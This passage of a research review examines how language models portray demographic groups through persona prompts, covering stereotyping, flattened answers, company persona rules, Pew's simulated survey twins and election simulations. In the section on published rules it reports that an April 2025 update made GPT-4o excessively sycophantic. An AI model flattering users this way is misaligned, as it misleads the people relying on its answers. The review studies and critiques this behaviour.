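Someone who wants to know a group's views often doesn't need a model to speak as a member of that group. If a teacher asks how Catholic parents regard sex education, a model can report the shares for and against with their source, explain the main reasons on each side, and say so if the only survey covered one country. A survey's date or sample size would not fit naturally into a speech that begins "As a Catholic mother, I".

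Third-person reports can stereotype too, especially when they leave out the spread. Suppose 55% of one group supports a policy and 45% of another does. A model could truthfully write that most of the first group is in favour and most of the second is against. But if we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that they give the same answer is

0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495

or about half. The pattern that the summary suggests, with the first person in favour and the second against, turns up only 30% of the time. A report that included both percentages would make the overlap much easier to see. Even then, if a model sorts every topic by ethnicity, readers may come to think that ethnicity explains more than it does.

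When a user wants dialogue, the model can write several members of the group who disagree. When Wang and colleagues asked models what it is like to be non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One human participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who qualifies as non-binary. A prompt for three non-binary people with different experiences would leave more room for such answers. But three voices of equal length suggest that their views are equally common. If surveys exist, the model can add how common each view is.

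Another option is to describe imagined people by what they do. Wang and colleagues note that designers are increasingly advised to build personas on behaviour instead of demographic traits. The designer of a bus-ticket app learns more about a user's likely difficulties from "pays in cash and travels with two small children" than from "low-income Latina", and avoids treating ethnicity as the explanation. This works less well when ethnicity is the subject, as in a study of how bus drivers treat Latina passengers.

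A model can also draw on interviews with members of the group. It can play a character based on one transcript or, more cautiously, search a collection of interviews and quote the relevant passages. Readers then know that someone said the quoted words, though the model still chooses whom to quote. Quoting also limits the model to the questions people answered, whereas a character based on a tenant's interview might give opinions on immigration when the tenant agreed only to talk about damp.

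Finally, a community can build or govern the model itself. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities, as well as individual users, to decide a system's goals. Governing a model includes controlling its data. The CARE principles for Indigenous data, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed, and kept control of the recordings. Its software transcribes real speakers and doesn't simulate them, so it is a better example of community control than of simulation.

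*Modular Pluralism*, a 2024 design by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, connects a large general model to smaller ones, each trained on text that represents one community. The large model can then draw on whichever small model fits the perspective a user requests. This may improve the answers, but a community gains no control over them unless it decides what goes into its model and who may use it.

Consultation falls in between. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked over 1,000 people worldwide how the company's models should behave. Real people answered for themselves, though OpenAI still wrote the rules. They largely agreed with the existing rules, and the company made some changes where they didn't.

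### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI publishes those rules as the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because someone seems to want to hear it. When the model relies on priorities that a user mentioned earlier, such as predictable working hours, it should state those assumptions so that the user can correct them.

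Askell and Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote much of *Claude's constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes its rule on personas. Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a human. It also must not deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona.

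These rules protect the user more than the group portrayed. Under Anthropic's rule, a model playing a Deaf woman must admit to being an AI when a user sincerely asks, but its portrayal could still be a crude stereotype. OpenAI's rule depends on what the user requests, regardless of what Deaf women want.

Published rules also describe what a company intends, which may differ from what its models do. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an earlier example, in which an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A sycophantic model that speaks as a member of a group is likely to portray that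 member the way users expect.

### Who would enforce the conditions

People who oppose simulated voices can reply that conditions like these will not hold once the capability exists. Most of the conditions concern an answer's purpose, which the answer doesn't reveal. A page of simulated reactions generated for a campaign's brainstorming looks the same when someone forwards it to the person buying advertisements. Novelli and colleagues concede that their bans are not self-enforcing, but defend them as a standard for holding parties accountable. There is some evidence that this can work. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2026) reports that Axios' use of Aaru's figure drew criticism partly because the article did not at first label it as simulated.

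Time pressure may lead even people who accept the conditions to relax them. Simulated results arrive within hours, while human focus groups take weeks to organise. Novelli and colleagues expect hurried strategists to choose the faster method, and their staff to lose the skill of telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. After several campaigns, a party may have nobody left who can run the human groups that the conditions require. Comparison with real people is also becoming less reliable. Some survey respondents now use language models to speed up their answers, as the New Statesman also notes, so a researcher who checks a simulation against such a survey is partly checking one model against another.

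The political communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley raises a different worry in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026). If politicians learn what the public thinks from AI and repeat it back, people may come to see themselves and one another through an artificial picture. A campaign could follow every rule in the table and still contribute to this, because the rules apply to one decision at a time.

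These are serious problems, but a complete ban would face most of them too. Anyone can download an open model and give it a persona prompt without anyone else knowing. Conditions on publishing and buying simulated results are easier to enforce, since news sites, pollsters and parties act in public and have reputations to lose. The poll aggregator that excludes synthetic polls can do so without controlling any model.

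Supporters of simulation object that the conditions are too strict. Human focus groups were never a perfect standard. Stromer-Galley herself says they left out the poor and the rich, and included too many white and middle-class people. A small party that can't afford focus groups may have to choose between simulated voters and no qualitative research, and Novelli and colleagues concede that simulation might be a net gain for some such parties. That depends on how wrong the simulated voters are, which a party can't find out without asking some real voters.

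## Whether simulated voices sound like members or like outsiders

A political party can check simulated voters' answers to a yes-or-no question against a poll. A simulated person's description of her life is harder to check, because two members of the same group may write completely different descriptions that are both accurate. One way to judge the description is by whether it reads more like what members of the group write or what outsiders imagine they would write.

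Members of a group can describe themselves quite differently from outsiders who imagine being members. Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea asked some people to describe themselves, and others to imagine being Black or White and then describe themselves. People imagining that they were Black produced the most stereotypes. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) gave language models the same kind of instruction, such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." According to Wang and colleagues, the models' descriptions contained more stereotypes than the people's.

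### Members, outsiders and four models

To compare simulated voices with both members and outsiders, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans. For each of 16 identities, 100 participants held the identity and 100 did not. The identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For example, 100 non-binary people wrote about being non-binary in America, while 48 women and 52 men wrote what they imagined a non-binary person would say.

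In July and August 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored the same questions and collected 100 answers from each model for each identity and question. They included Wizard Vicuna because its developer had removed moralising answers from its training examples, so any fault it shared with the others was unlikely to come from safety training. For the political questions, they used a large election survey to find the two topics on which each kind of identity made the most difference. For gender, these were immigration and gun regulation.

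Wang and colleagues then used six measures to test whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'. They first deleted phrases such as "as a woman", which would have made the comparison trivial. Four of the measures are distances between texts. Two of these depend on shared words and word pairs, and the other two use Sentence-BERT, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each kind of distance, they calculated the average over all the human answers and the distance to the nearest one. For the last two measures, they scored each answer from 1 to 5, for instance for how hard it makes life in America seem, and compared the average scores and the distributions of scores.

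Each identity has 24 comparisons (four models times six measures) on the question of what its members' lives are like, and 48 on the two political questions combined. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of members.

| Simulated identity | "What is it like?" (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
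| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

If the models had been equally close to both, chance would have produced fewer than one such result in 24. On the political questions, the count was also 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women. The effect did not appear when people and models judged toxicity or rewrote gloomy messages positively.

The counts are less decisive than they look. All 24 comparisons for an identity use the same 200 human answers, so a quirk in those answers could affect many comparisons at once. A significant result also shows the direction of a difference but not its size.

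A bigger problem is that the test only makes sense if members and outsiders write differently. Wang and colleagues checked this and found no significant difference in many cases. The difference was clearest for Black people and Black women, who are not among the groups with the highest counts. If members and outsiders write much the same things, a model can be slightly closer to the outsiders without misrepresenting anyone.

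Some participants probably used ChatGPT. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that eight of the people imitating women had used it, but that none of the women had. This would make the outsiders' answers more like a model's and exaggerate the effect for women. But the numbers are small, and for men and Millennials the suspected answers came more often from members, which would understate the effect.

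### What a distance between texts can show

Shared wording is a crude measure of shared meaning. "I worry about rent" and "I worry about guns" contain nine different words and adjacent word pairs in total, and share five of them. Their Jaccard distance, the proportion they do not share, is therefore 4/9, or 0.44. "Rent keeps me awake" means nearly the same as the first sentence but shares only the word "rent" with it, so the distance is 0.92. Sentence-BERT would probably do better here, but its scores reflect tone and style as well as opinion.

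Averages create a subtler problem. To compare texts with Sentence-BERT, researchers in effect treat each one as an arrow of length 1. The average distance from a model's answer e to a group's answers is then

average distance = 1 − e · m

where m is the average of the group's arrows. The more the group's answers differ from one another, the more the arrows cancel out and the shorter m becomes. Suppose m has length 0.6 for members and 0.8 for outsiders, and both averages point exactly the same way as the model's answer. The answer is then 0.4 from the members and 0.2 from the outsiders. It counts as closer to the outsiders only because they agreed more with one another.

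A merely bland answer could therefore look like a misportrayal. Comparing average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 avoids this problem, so agreement among all six measures is stronger evidence than a result on any one of them. On the question about the personas' lives, nearly all six measures agreed for the White personas, but not for the non-binary ones.

Wang and colleagues describe many members' answers, including those about being non-binary, as full of emotional and personal anecdotes. Neither outsiders nor models have their own anecdotes about being non-binary, so the lack of anecdotes, rather than a false belief about non-binary people, may also explain part of the resemblance between their answers.

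Although the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers, they may still have been unlike both. They varied even more from one prompted identity to another than the outsiders' imitations did, so the models may have been producing caricatures that few people of any group would write.

Human readers can judge qualities that distances don't measure, such as whether a person seems credible. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a case study of Bangladesh, compared answers by real and simulated people on a rating scale covering credibility, empathy and four other qualities. The real people's answers scored higher for every category of persona.

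### Flat answers and three attempted repairs

The evidence for flattening is stronger because it doesn't depend on a comparison with outsiders. On every question, all four models that Wang and colleagues tested gave less varied answers than members did, by nearly all of the study's four measures of variety. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five possible scores.

Raising GPT-4's temperature did not fix this. At a temperature of 1.4, the share of unusual words and phrases matched people's, but only because the model had started writing nonsense such as "cutramTes".

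Replacing the identity label with a name worked better for Black personas, though it addresses misportrayal more than flatness. With Llama 2, it sometimes failed for Black men.

Lutz and colleagues found that names also helped in five newer open models, which wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. The models used fewer words typical of a single group when the prompt gave a title and surname, or when it presented the identity in an interview. Names also made the models less likely to answer English prompts in Spanish. With prompts such as "Think of a Hispanic woman", one model wrote about 99% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English. With names, the figure was below 5% for every model and form of prompt.

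But a name can also suggest the wrong group. Lutz and colleagues took surnames common among Black Americans from census data, and one of the resulting characters was "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a history enthusiast from Paris. Surnames also don't indicate whether someone is blind or non-binary, so this fix helps least with two of the three groups that the models Wang and colleagues tested misportrayed most consistently.

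The third fix is to replace demographic labels with invented biographies. The biographies scored highest on variety, but partly because the models repeated details from them, which the measures counted as variety. Still, every model could reach its widest range of reactions without demographic labels, and even star signs and Myers-Briggs personality types worked well with Wizard Vicuna.

### An engineer and her simulated counterparts

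*A Tale of Two Identities*, a later paper by Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), compared simulated people with 126 Americans. Each American answered six open questions about themselves, giving 756 self-descriptions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions as a counterpart of each person. Each model did this with four amounts of information about the person, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, which produced 1,512 personas.

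One participant was a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects. She wrote that she was a single parent of five, volunteered as a patient advocate, and spent too much time in doctors' offices because of a damaged immune system. She did not mention her race. An earlier version of the paper by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues includes GPT-4o's portrayals of her. Given only her race, the model produced a teacher who grew up with gospel music and brought Black history into the classroom. Given her full profile, it produced an engineer, but one whose defining trait was resilience and who had often been the only woman and person of colour in the room. The comparison is imperfect because the engineer's passage seems to answer a different one of the six questions, the one about defining traits.

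To see whether this pattern was general, the researchers looked for marked words, which are significantly more common in one group's texts than in a reference group's. For each word they calculated

z = (log-odds in the group's texts − log-odds in the reference texts) / standard error

and treated the word as distinctive if z was above 1.96 or below −1.96. With White personas as the reference, the marked words for simulated Hispanic people included "abuela" and "salsa", and those for simulated Asian people included "kimchi". The words that marked real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science" and "god". For real Asian participants they included "math" and "anime", which many readers would call stereotypes if a model had chosen them. So a marked word is not proof of a false portrait. The better evidence is that the simulated people's marked words mostly concerned ancestry and culture,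 while the real people's mostly concerned work, study, family and hobbies.

The same contrast appears in how much the texts varied. Among real people, the average distance between two texts was about the same within a racial group (1.86 to 1.97) as in the whole sample (1.91), so race predicted little about what someone would write. Among personas that the models created from race alone, the average was 1.62 overall and 1.68 for White personas, but only 1.11 for Asian personas and 1.10 for American Indian ones. Giving the models a full profile raised their overall average only to 1.71. These figures are higher than the published formula allows, probably because the researchers doubled them, but they can still be compared with one another.

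The design is flawed, however, because the researchers told participants that the study concerned self-description and did not mention their race, whereas every prompt stated the persona's race. A woman who had just read "You are a 52-year-old Black woman" might also write more about being Black. The study is a fair test of persona prompts as people normally use them, but it can't separate the models' habits from the effect of mentioning race.

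The simulated people were also more cheerful than the real participants. On a scale from −1 to 1, one program rated the tone of Hispanic personas at 0.81 and of real Hispanic participants at 0.48. The gap for White people was smaller, at 0.77 compared with 0.59. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that personas became more positive as models supplied more of the details. This cheerfulness makes the stereotypes hard to catch, because a filter that looks for insults won't flag a paragraph praising someone's resilience.

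### Playing a queer character and talking to one

In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) tested whether models give queer characters the same range of ordinary concerns as other characters. When they asked Llama 3.1, playing "a man", where it worked, it answered that it was an engineer at a heavy machinery plant. Playing "a queer man", it answered that it was a librarian at a community centre, which it praised for being inclusive. Either answer is plausible on its own, but the queer characters in these models kept returning to their identity.

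The researchers had the model play a queer person in some prompts and talk to a queer user in others. Another model then judged whether each text mentioned or implied the person's gender or sexuality. In everyday conversation, the share of texts that did so was 40 to 58 percentage points higher for queer identities than for others when the model played the person, but only 1 to 18 points higher when the user had the identity. These results cover the largest versions tested of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

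This matters for deciding whether a model should adapt to a user or impersonate someone like the user. The same models mostly discussed holidays with a queer user without dwelling on the user's sexuality, but dwelt on it when they spoke as a queer person. Medical conversations were an exception. Gemma 3's gap was 55 points when it played a doctor with a queer patient, slightly more than when it played the patient.

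Ghosal and colleagues had no texts by real queer people for comparison, so they can't say how much of the gap is false. The judge was a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and it may have noticed that a gay man who mentions his husband implies his sexuality but missed that a straight man who mentions his wife does too. The researchers also asked whether the text focused more on gender or sexuality than on the setting. For characters in everyday conversation, the gap on this question was still 33 to 43 points, which is harder to explain by the mention of a husband.

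A persona may also leave deeper habits of language unchanged. People tend to use abstract terms for behaviour that fits a stereotype ("he is aggressive") and concrete ones for behaviour that does not ("he pushed someone"). Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) looked for this pattern in short texts by six open models in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*. They compared 11 personas with the ordinary assistant and found that the personas had only a limited effect on how abstract the language was. A text in the voice of a marginalised group may therefore repeat the assistant's generalisations while seeming to have a member's authority.

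### Impersonating a group and predicting it

Despite these faults, asking models to impersonate members of a group can work better than asking them to predict what the group would say. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) reports one such case. Participants viewed abstract art and inkblots, which have no established meaning for any group. Some said what they saw, and others predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would see. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 did both tasks, giving their own interpretations under prompts such as "You are a Republican".

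A classifier then predicted which party each answer belonged to from its words alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Source of the answers | Speaking for oneself or as a persona | Predicting what the group would see |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 | 64% | 79% |

Real Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things, but people exaggerated the difference when they predicted it. The answers from GPT-4o mini's personas also hardly differed by party, though they were far more uniform than people's. When the model was used to predict the difference between the parties, it produced a sharp division that matched neither the real answers nor its own personas' answers. Training the models on participants' answers did not fix this.

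A first-person prompt does not always produce more stereotypes than a third-person one. It did produce them when the models played introverts and extroverts, whose answers the classifiers told apart 77 to 84% of the time. The experiment is also an unusually hard test of prediction, because no survey records what Democrats see in an inkblot, and a model limited to published findings would have had none to report.

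A model can answer factual questions about a group correctly and still misdescribe it. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, studied how models describe nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hmong, whom the Chinese government classifies as Miao. They asked yes-or-no questions about ties across the border and, separately, open questions about the same ties. In the open answers, GPT-5.1 presented a people as belonging to a single nation in 10.1% of cases in English, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 62.6% of cases in Chinese. The models had often answered the matching yes-or-no question correctly. A developer who tests a model only with factual questions about a group could miss this fault.

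### Whether newer models have escaped these faults

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would keep misportraying and flattening groups as long as developers trained them on ordinary web text in the usual way. The prediction has held up well for flattening, which appeared in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. Survey answers suggest that it persists in much newer models. According to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models also exaggerate how much a person's group determines their answers, so members of a simulated group can be too similar to each other and too different from members of other groups.

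Larger models have not reliably done better. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 did best with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and Gemma 3, with 27 billion, did worst.

A correct prediction doesn't show that the reason given for it is right, though, because later training can make answers more alike even if they were varied after the model learned to predict text. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that base models, which have not had this later training, are better suited to simulations that generate text, but it still recommends checking them against real people before relying on them.

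It is less certain whether newer models still sound like outsiders. *A Tale of Two Identities* and *Unequal Voices* did not collect outsiders' imitations, so they show that models overemphasise identity, but not that models do so the way outsiders would. GPT-4o and the other models in *A Tale of Two Identities* are also several generations old, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that newer models differ too much from one another for any one to represent the rest. Wang and colleagues have published the models' answers, but their consent form did not allow them to publish the participants'. Anyone else who wants to repeat their test on a current model will have to recruit members and outsiders again.

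## How closely simulated groups match real survey answers

Chapekis, Lau, Smith and colleagues made one of the most detailed comparisons of simulated and real survey answers, using digital twins of the people on Pew's survey panel. Across nearly 300 questions, the share of twins who chose an answer differed from the share of real people who did by an average of 12 percentage points. On about 28% of the questions, the difference was more than 15 points.

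### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center surveyed its panel in January, March and April 2026 on subjects ranging from Trump's presidency to sleep. It then put the same questions to Claude Opus 4.6, which answered as a simulated twin of each panelist. Pew reports 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. Each twin saw the questions and answer choices in the same order as its panelist. Pew started the March and April simulations the day after the real surveys closed, so that opinion had little time to change.

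The error was almost the same in January (11.3 points) as in April (11.2 points), even though Pew used the January survey to try out different set-ups, which could have lowered the January error. The March survey, which dealt mostly with other countries, had an error of 14.7 points.

An average error of 12 points is very large for a survey. If a country is evenly split on a question, a random sample of eleven people will miss the real share by about 12 points on average. Truly random samples are hard to get, and Pew Research Center puts its response rate at about 3% once it counts everyone who dropped out or refused at any stage. But pollsters can reduce chance errors by questioning more people, while adding more twins mostly repeats the same mistakes.

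The twins also missed many of the less common answers, as one would expect if a model tends to give the most likely answer. On 47% of the questions, the twins left at least one answer unchosen, which the real panel never did. In an example from Pew Research Center, 98% of the twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. The problem extended to facts about people's lives. About 20% of real adults have trouble falling asleep every day or most days, but only 1% of the twins did, so a clinic that used the twins to plan its services would greatly underestimate how many people have serious insomnia.

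The twins also missed a change in opinion. Trump's approval among real adults fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, but among the twins it was 46% both times. Most of the error came from Republicans. In April, 88% of their twins approved, compared with 69% of the real people. Pew Research Center found that the twins of Democrats were only three points off. People most want a poll when a president's supporters start to stop supporting him, which is also when party becomes a worse guide to someone's opinion of him.

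### The same twins with a different model

Pew also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1, which had an average error of 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. These averages are fairly close, but Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) shows that the two models simulated very different publics.

| Percentage who... | Real people | Opus 4.6 twins | GPT-5.1 twins |
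|---|---|---|---|
| are dissatisfied with the way things are going | 69 | 70 | 100 |
| see clear solutions to most big issues | 56 | 25 | 57 |
| want abortion legal in all or most cases | 60 | 62 | 48 |
| approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters) | 65 | 46 | 88 |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of a scale, such as "extremely", while Opus tended to choose ones in the middle. In GPT-5.1's results, almost all of Trump's voters were devoted to him, while in Opus's about half were lukewarm. The models' results also differed on whether most Republicans viewed the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., favourably. Among real Republicans, 74% did, as did 85% of Opus's simulated Republicans, but 63% of GPT-5.1's viewed him unfavourably.

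Pew found no subject on which either Opus or GPT-5.1 was reliably better, so a researcher can't simply choose the better model for each subject. Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists the questions on which each model came within five points of the real result. Both did so on whether people had a retirement account, which is fairly easy to guess from someone's age and income. Opus came close on satisfaction with the country, and GPT-5.1 on whether there are clear solutions to the country's problems, but nobody could have known this without the real answers.

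### Whether small samples explain the errors for some groups

Averaged over the three surveys, the twins' error was 12.5 points for White adults, 13.5 for Asian adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 15.1 for Black adults. It was 13.6 for Democrats and 16.1 for Republicans, including people who lean towards each party.

Some of the mismatch could come from the real survey. A survey that reaches few members of a group estimates their answers imprecisely, so even a perfect simulation would not match its results exactly. One can check this by comparing the errors in January with the sample sizes and margins of error that Pew Research Center (2026) published for the same survey.

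| Group | Real respondents | Margin of error (points) | Twins' average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,773 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Hispanic | 973 | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| Black | 830 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 818 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Asian | 544 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Republican | 3,913 | 2.1 | 15.1 |
| Democratic | 4,343 | 2.0 | 12.2 |

The errors don't grow as the samples shrink, so small samples don't explain them. The survey included almost the same number of young adults as Black adults, but the error was 2.5 points larger for Black adults. Asian adults were the smallest group but had a smaller error than Black or Hispanic adults. Republicans were one of the biggest groups and had the largest error.

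Chance error is also too small to account for most of the difference between groups, and for Republicans it accounts for almost none. A margin of 4.7 points means chance alone would shift a typical result for Black adults by about 1.9 points. Because it would make some of the twins' errors bigger and others smaller, it would add much less than 1.9 points to an average that is already above 12. These margins are for the full January sample of 8,512, and Pew made twins of only 6,700, so the true margins are probably a little wider for most groups. Chance may matter more in March, when the survey was about half the size and the error for Black adults reached 18.5 points.

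Combining the groups also hides some of the errors. The average error for the whole population was 12.4 points, lower than for any of the four racial and ethnic groups or either party, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another answer yes to a question. A model that reversed the two figures would be wrong about both groups by 60 points, but if the groups were the same size, it would still get the total exactly right.

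Pew's twins tended to exaggerate real differences between the two parties. About 45% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans think it is bad for the country that some people have a billion dollars or more. Among their twins, the figures were 86% and 9%, which more than doubles the gap. 58% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats have a favourable opinion of Israel, compared with 95% and 22% of their twins. Pew Research Center found many cases like these, in which a view that was common in a party became nearly universal among its twins.

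### Moving an answer towards a group and past it

In March 2026, Pew asked Americans how likely they were to follow the men's football World Cup that summer. Among real adults, 42% of Hispanic people and 25% of everyone else said they were at least somewhat likely to follow it, a gap of 17 points. Among the twins, the figures were 97% and 22%, a gap of 75 points.

| How likely to follow the World Cup (%) | Hispanic adults | Their twins | Other adults | Their twins |
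|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very | 25 | 56 | 12 | 1 |
| Somewhat | 17 | 41 | 13 | 21 |
| Not too | 20 | 2 | 20 | 61 |
| Not at all | 28 | 0 | 51 | 17 |
| Not sure | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model correctly predicted that Hispanic adults are more interested than others on average, but it overstated how much this tells us about any one of them. Of the Hispanic adults, 28% said they were not at all likely to follow the tournament, while none of their simulated twins gave that answer. The model's figure for other adults was much closer, at 22% compared with the real 25%, but half of these adults said they were not at all likely to follow it, while most of their twins chose the milder "not too likely".

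Other results from the same survey suggest that the model relied too much on ethnicity. Pew Research Center's *Who do Americans think is going to win the World Cup?* (2026) reports that 44% of Asian adults were likely to follow the tournament, slightly more than the share of Hispanic adults. The share was 54% among immigrants and 23% among people born in the United States. Birthplace seems to matter a good deal, and the stereotype of the Hispanic football fan leaves it out.

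A developer who wanted to know whether a model can take a Hispanic perspective might change the identity in the prompt and see whether the answer moves in the expected direction. By that test, the model did very well. Wu and Bodhwani, in a section of their October 2026 review headed "Movement Is Not Fidelity", explain why the test is inadequate and propose a better one. It compares the model's answers with the real group's answers both before and after steering:

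Δ = D(default, group) − D(steered, group)

Here D is some measure of the distance between two sets of answers. Δ is positive if steering brought the model's answers closer to the group's, and negative if it moved them further away.

Pew did not record what the model would say with no profile at all, so we have to assume a default. Suppose it is 22%, the figure for the non-Hispanic twins, and let D be the difference in the percentage likely to follow the World Cup. Before steering, the model is 20 points from the real Hispanic figure of 42%. Afterwards, at 97%, it is 55 points away. So

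Δ = 20 − 55 = −35

The answer moved in the right direction but overshot the target and ended nearly three times as far from it as it started. Any figure between 22% and 62% would have given a positive result.

The score depends on how one measures distance. If D is instead the smallest share of people who would have to change their answer for the two full sets of answers to match, it grows from about 44 points to about 62. The score is still negative, but less so, because the default answers already matched the real ones poorly when "not too" and "not at all" count as different answers.

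Wu and Bodhwani add two conditions. The improvement should hold when the prompt is reworded, and steering should not change answers to questions on which the real groups hardly differ. The second condition directly checks for stereotyping, because a model that gives different Hispanic and non-Hispanic answers to a question on which everyone agrees must have invented the difference. It also requires researchers to test dull questions, which they may be tempted to leave out.

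### From GPT-3 to the 2026 Senate elections

Much of the early optimism about simulated respondents came from *Out of One, Many*, which Argyle and colleagues published in 2023. They gave GPT-3 written descriptions of thousands of people who took part in American election surveys between 2012 and 2020, and asked how each would vote. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the model's answers matched people's actual votes about 90% of the time. American votes follow party loyalty so closely that they are among the easiest things to predict about a person, which makes this figure less impressive than it would otherwise be.

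In an influential 2024 reply, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. The second finding is a problem for researchers who want to repeat a study. If a company has changed its model since the original study, they can't tell whether a different result reflects a change in public opinion or in the software.

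In most tests, the model may also have read about the result during training. Verasight avoided this by predicting the November 2026 elections five weeks beforehand, using GPT-6-sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. It chose the mix of voters to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party membership, so the method relied partly on real people's votes and survey answers. Verasight sells surveys of real people and has an interest in the outcome, but it published the design, and anyone can check the election results.

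| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical miss here is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. An error of 8.3 points in the margin means each candidate's share was off by only about 4 points, because each point that shifts from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two. The simulated voters were therefore much more accurate than Pew's twins were on opinion questions, though less accurate than the polls.

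The simulation did worse than the polls partly because it leaned more towards Republicans. With the average lean removed from both, the remaining error is about 6.0 points for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, a difference that small proves little. It does suggest that the model ranked the states almost as well as the polls did, but one would expect that from a method that started with each state's previous result.

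Verasight's simulated groups got the direction of most differences between groups right but, in contrast to Pew's twins, made those differences too small. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who did not vote in 2024, whose answers are hardest to predict from a party label.

The contrast with Pew may come from how the researchers obtained the answers, though the models and subjects also differed. Verasight asked for the probability that each simulated person would vote a certain way, while each of Pew's twins had to choose one answer. Suppose a model gives every Hispanic adult a 60% chance of following the World Cup and every other adult a 45% chance. Averaging the probabilities gives a gap of 15 points. But if each twin gives the more likely answer, every Hispanic twin will say yes and every other twin no, and the gap becomes 100 points. Wu and Bodhwani warn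 against treating a model's probabilities and its chosen answers as the same thing. The same model could understate or exaggerate group differences, depending on which a researcher used.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Studies of whole nations have found much the same pattern as studies of groups within the United States. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues compared a model's answers with surveys from many countries. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named another country, its answers moved closer to those of people there, but sometimes reflected stereotypes about the country.

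The results from Tao and colleagues look more encouraging. Naming a country brought later GPT versions closer to real answers for 71 to 81% of countries. This comparison is in effect a version of Wu and Bodhwani's test, not just a check that the answers moved. For the remaining countries, naming the country did not help or made the match worse, and a user in one of them can't tell this from the answers.

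A model can closely match each country's survey answers and still misrepresent how the countries differ. Suppose 45% of people in one country and 55% in another support a policy. A model that estimates 50% for both shows no difference, while one that estimates 40% and 60% doubles the real one. Both are off by an average of five points, so the average error doesn't distinguish them. Wu and Bodhwani describe a recent measure, Cultural Divergence Preservation, that scores both kinds of mistake.

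The comparison also treats each country as a single target. Ziaei's simulated Nigerians gave far less varied answers than real Nigerians, even after the model was trained on survey answers. A model can therefore move closer to Nigeria's average answer while giving a worse idea of what Nigerians disagree about.

### Judging hate speech in character

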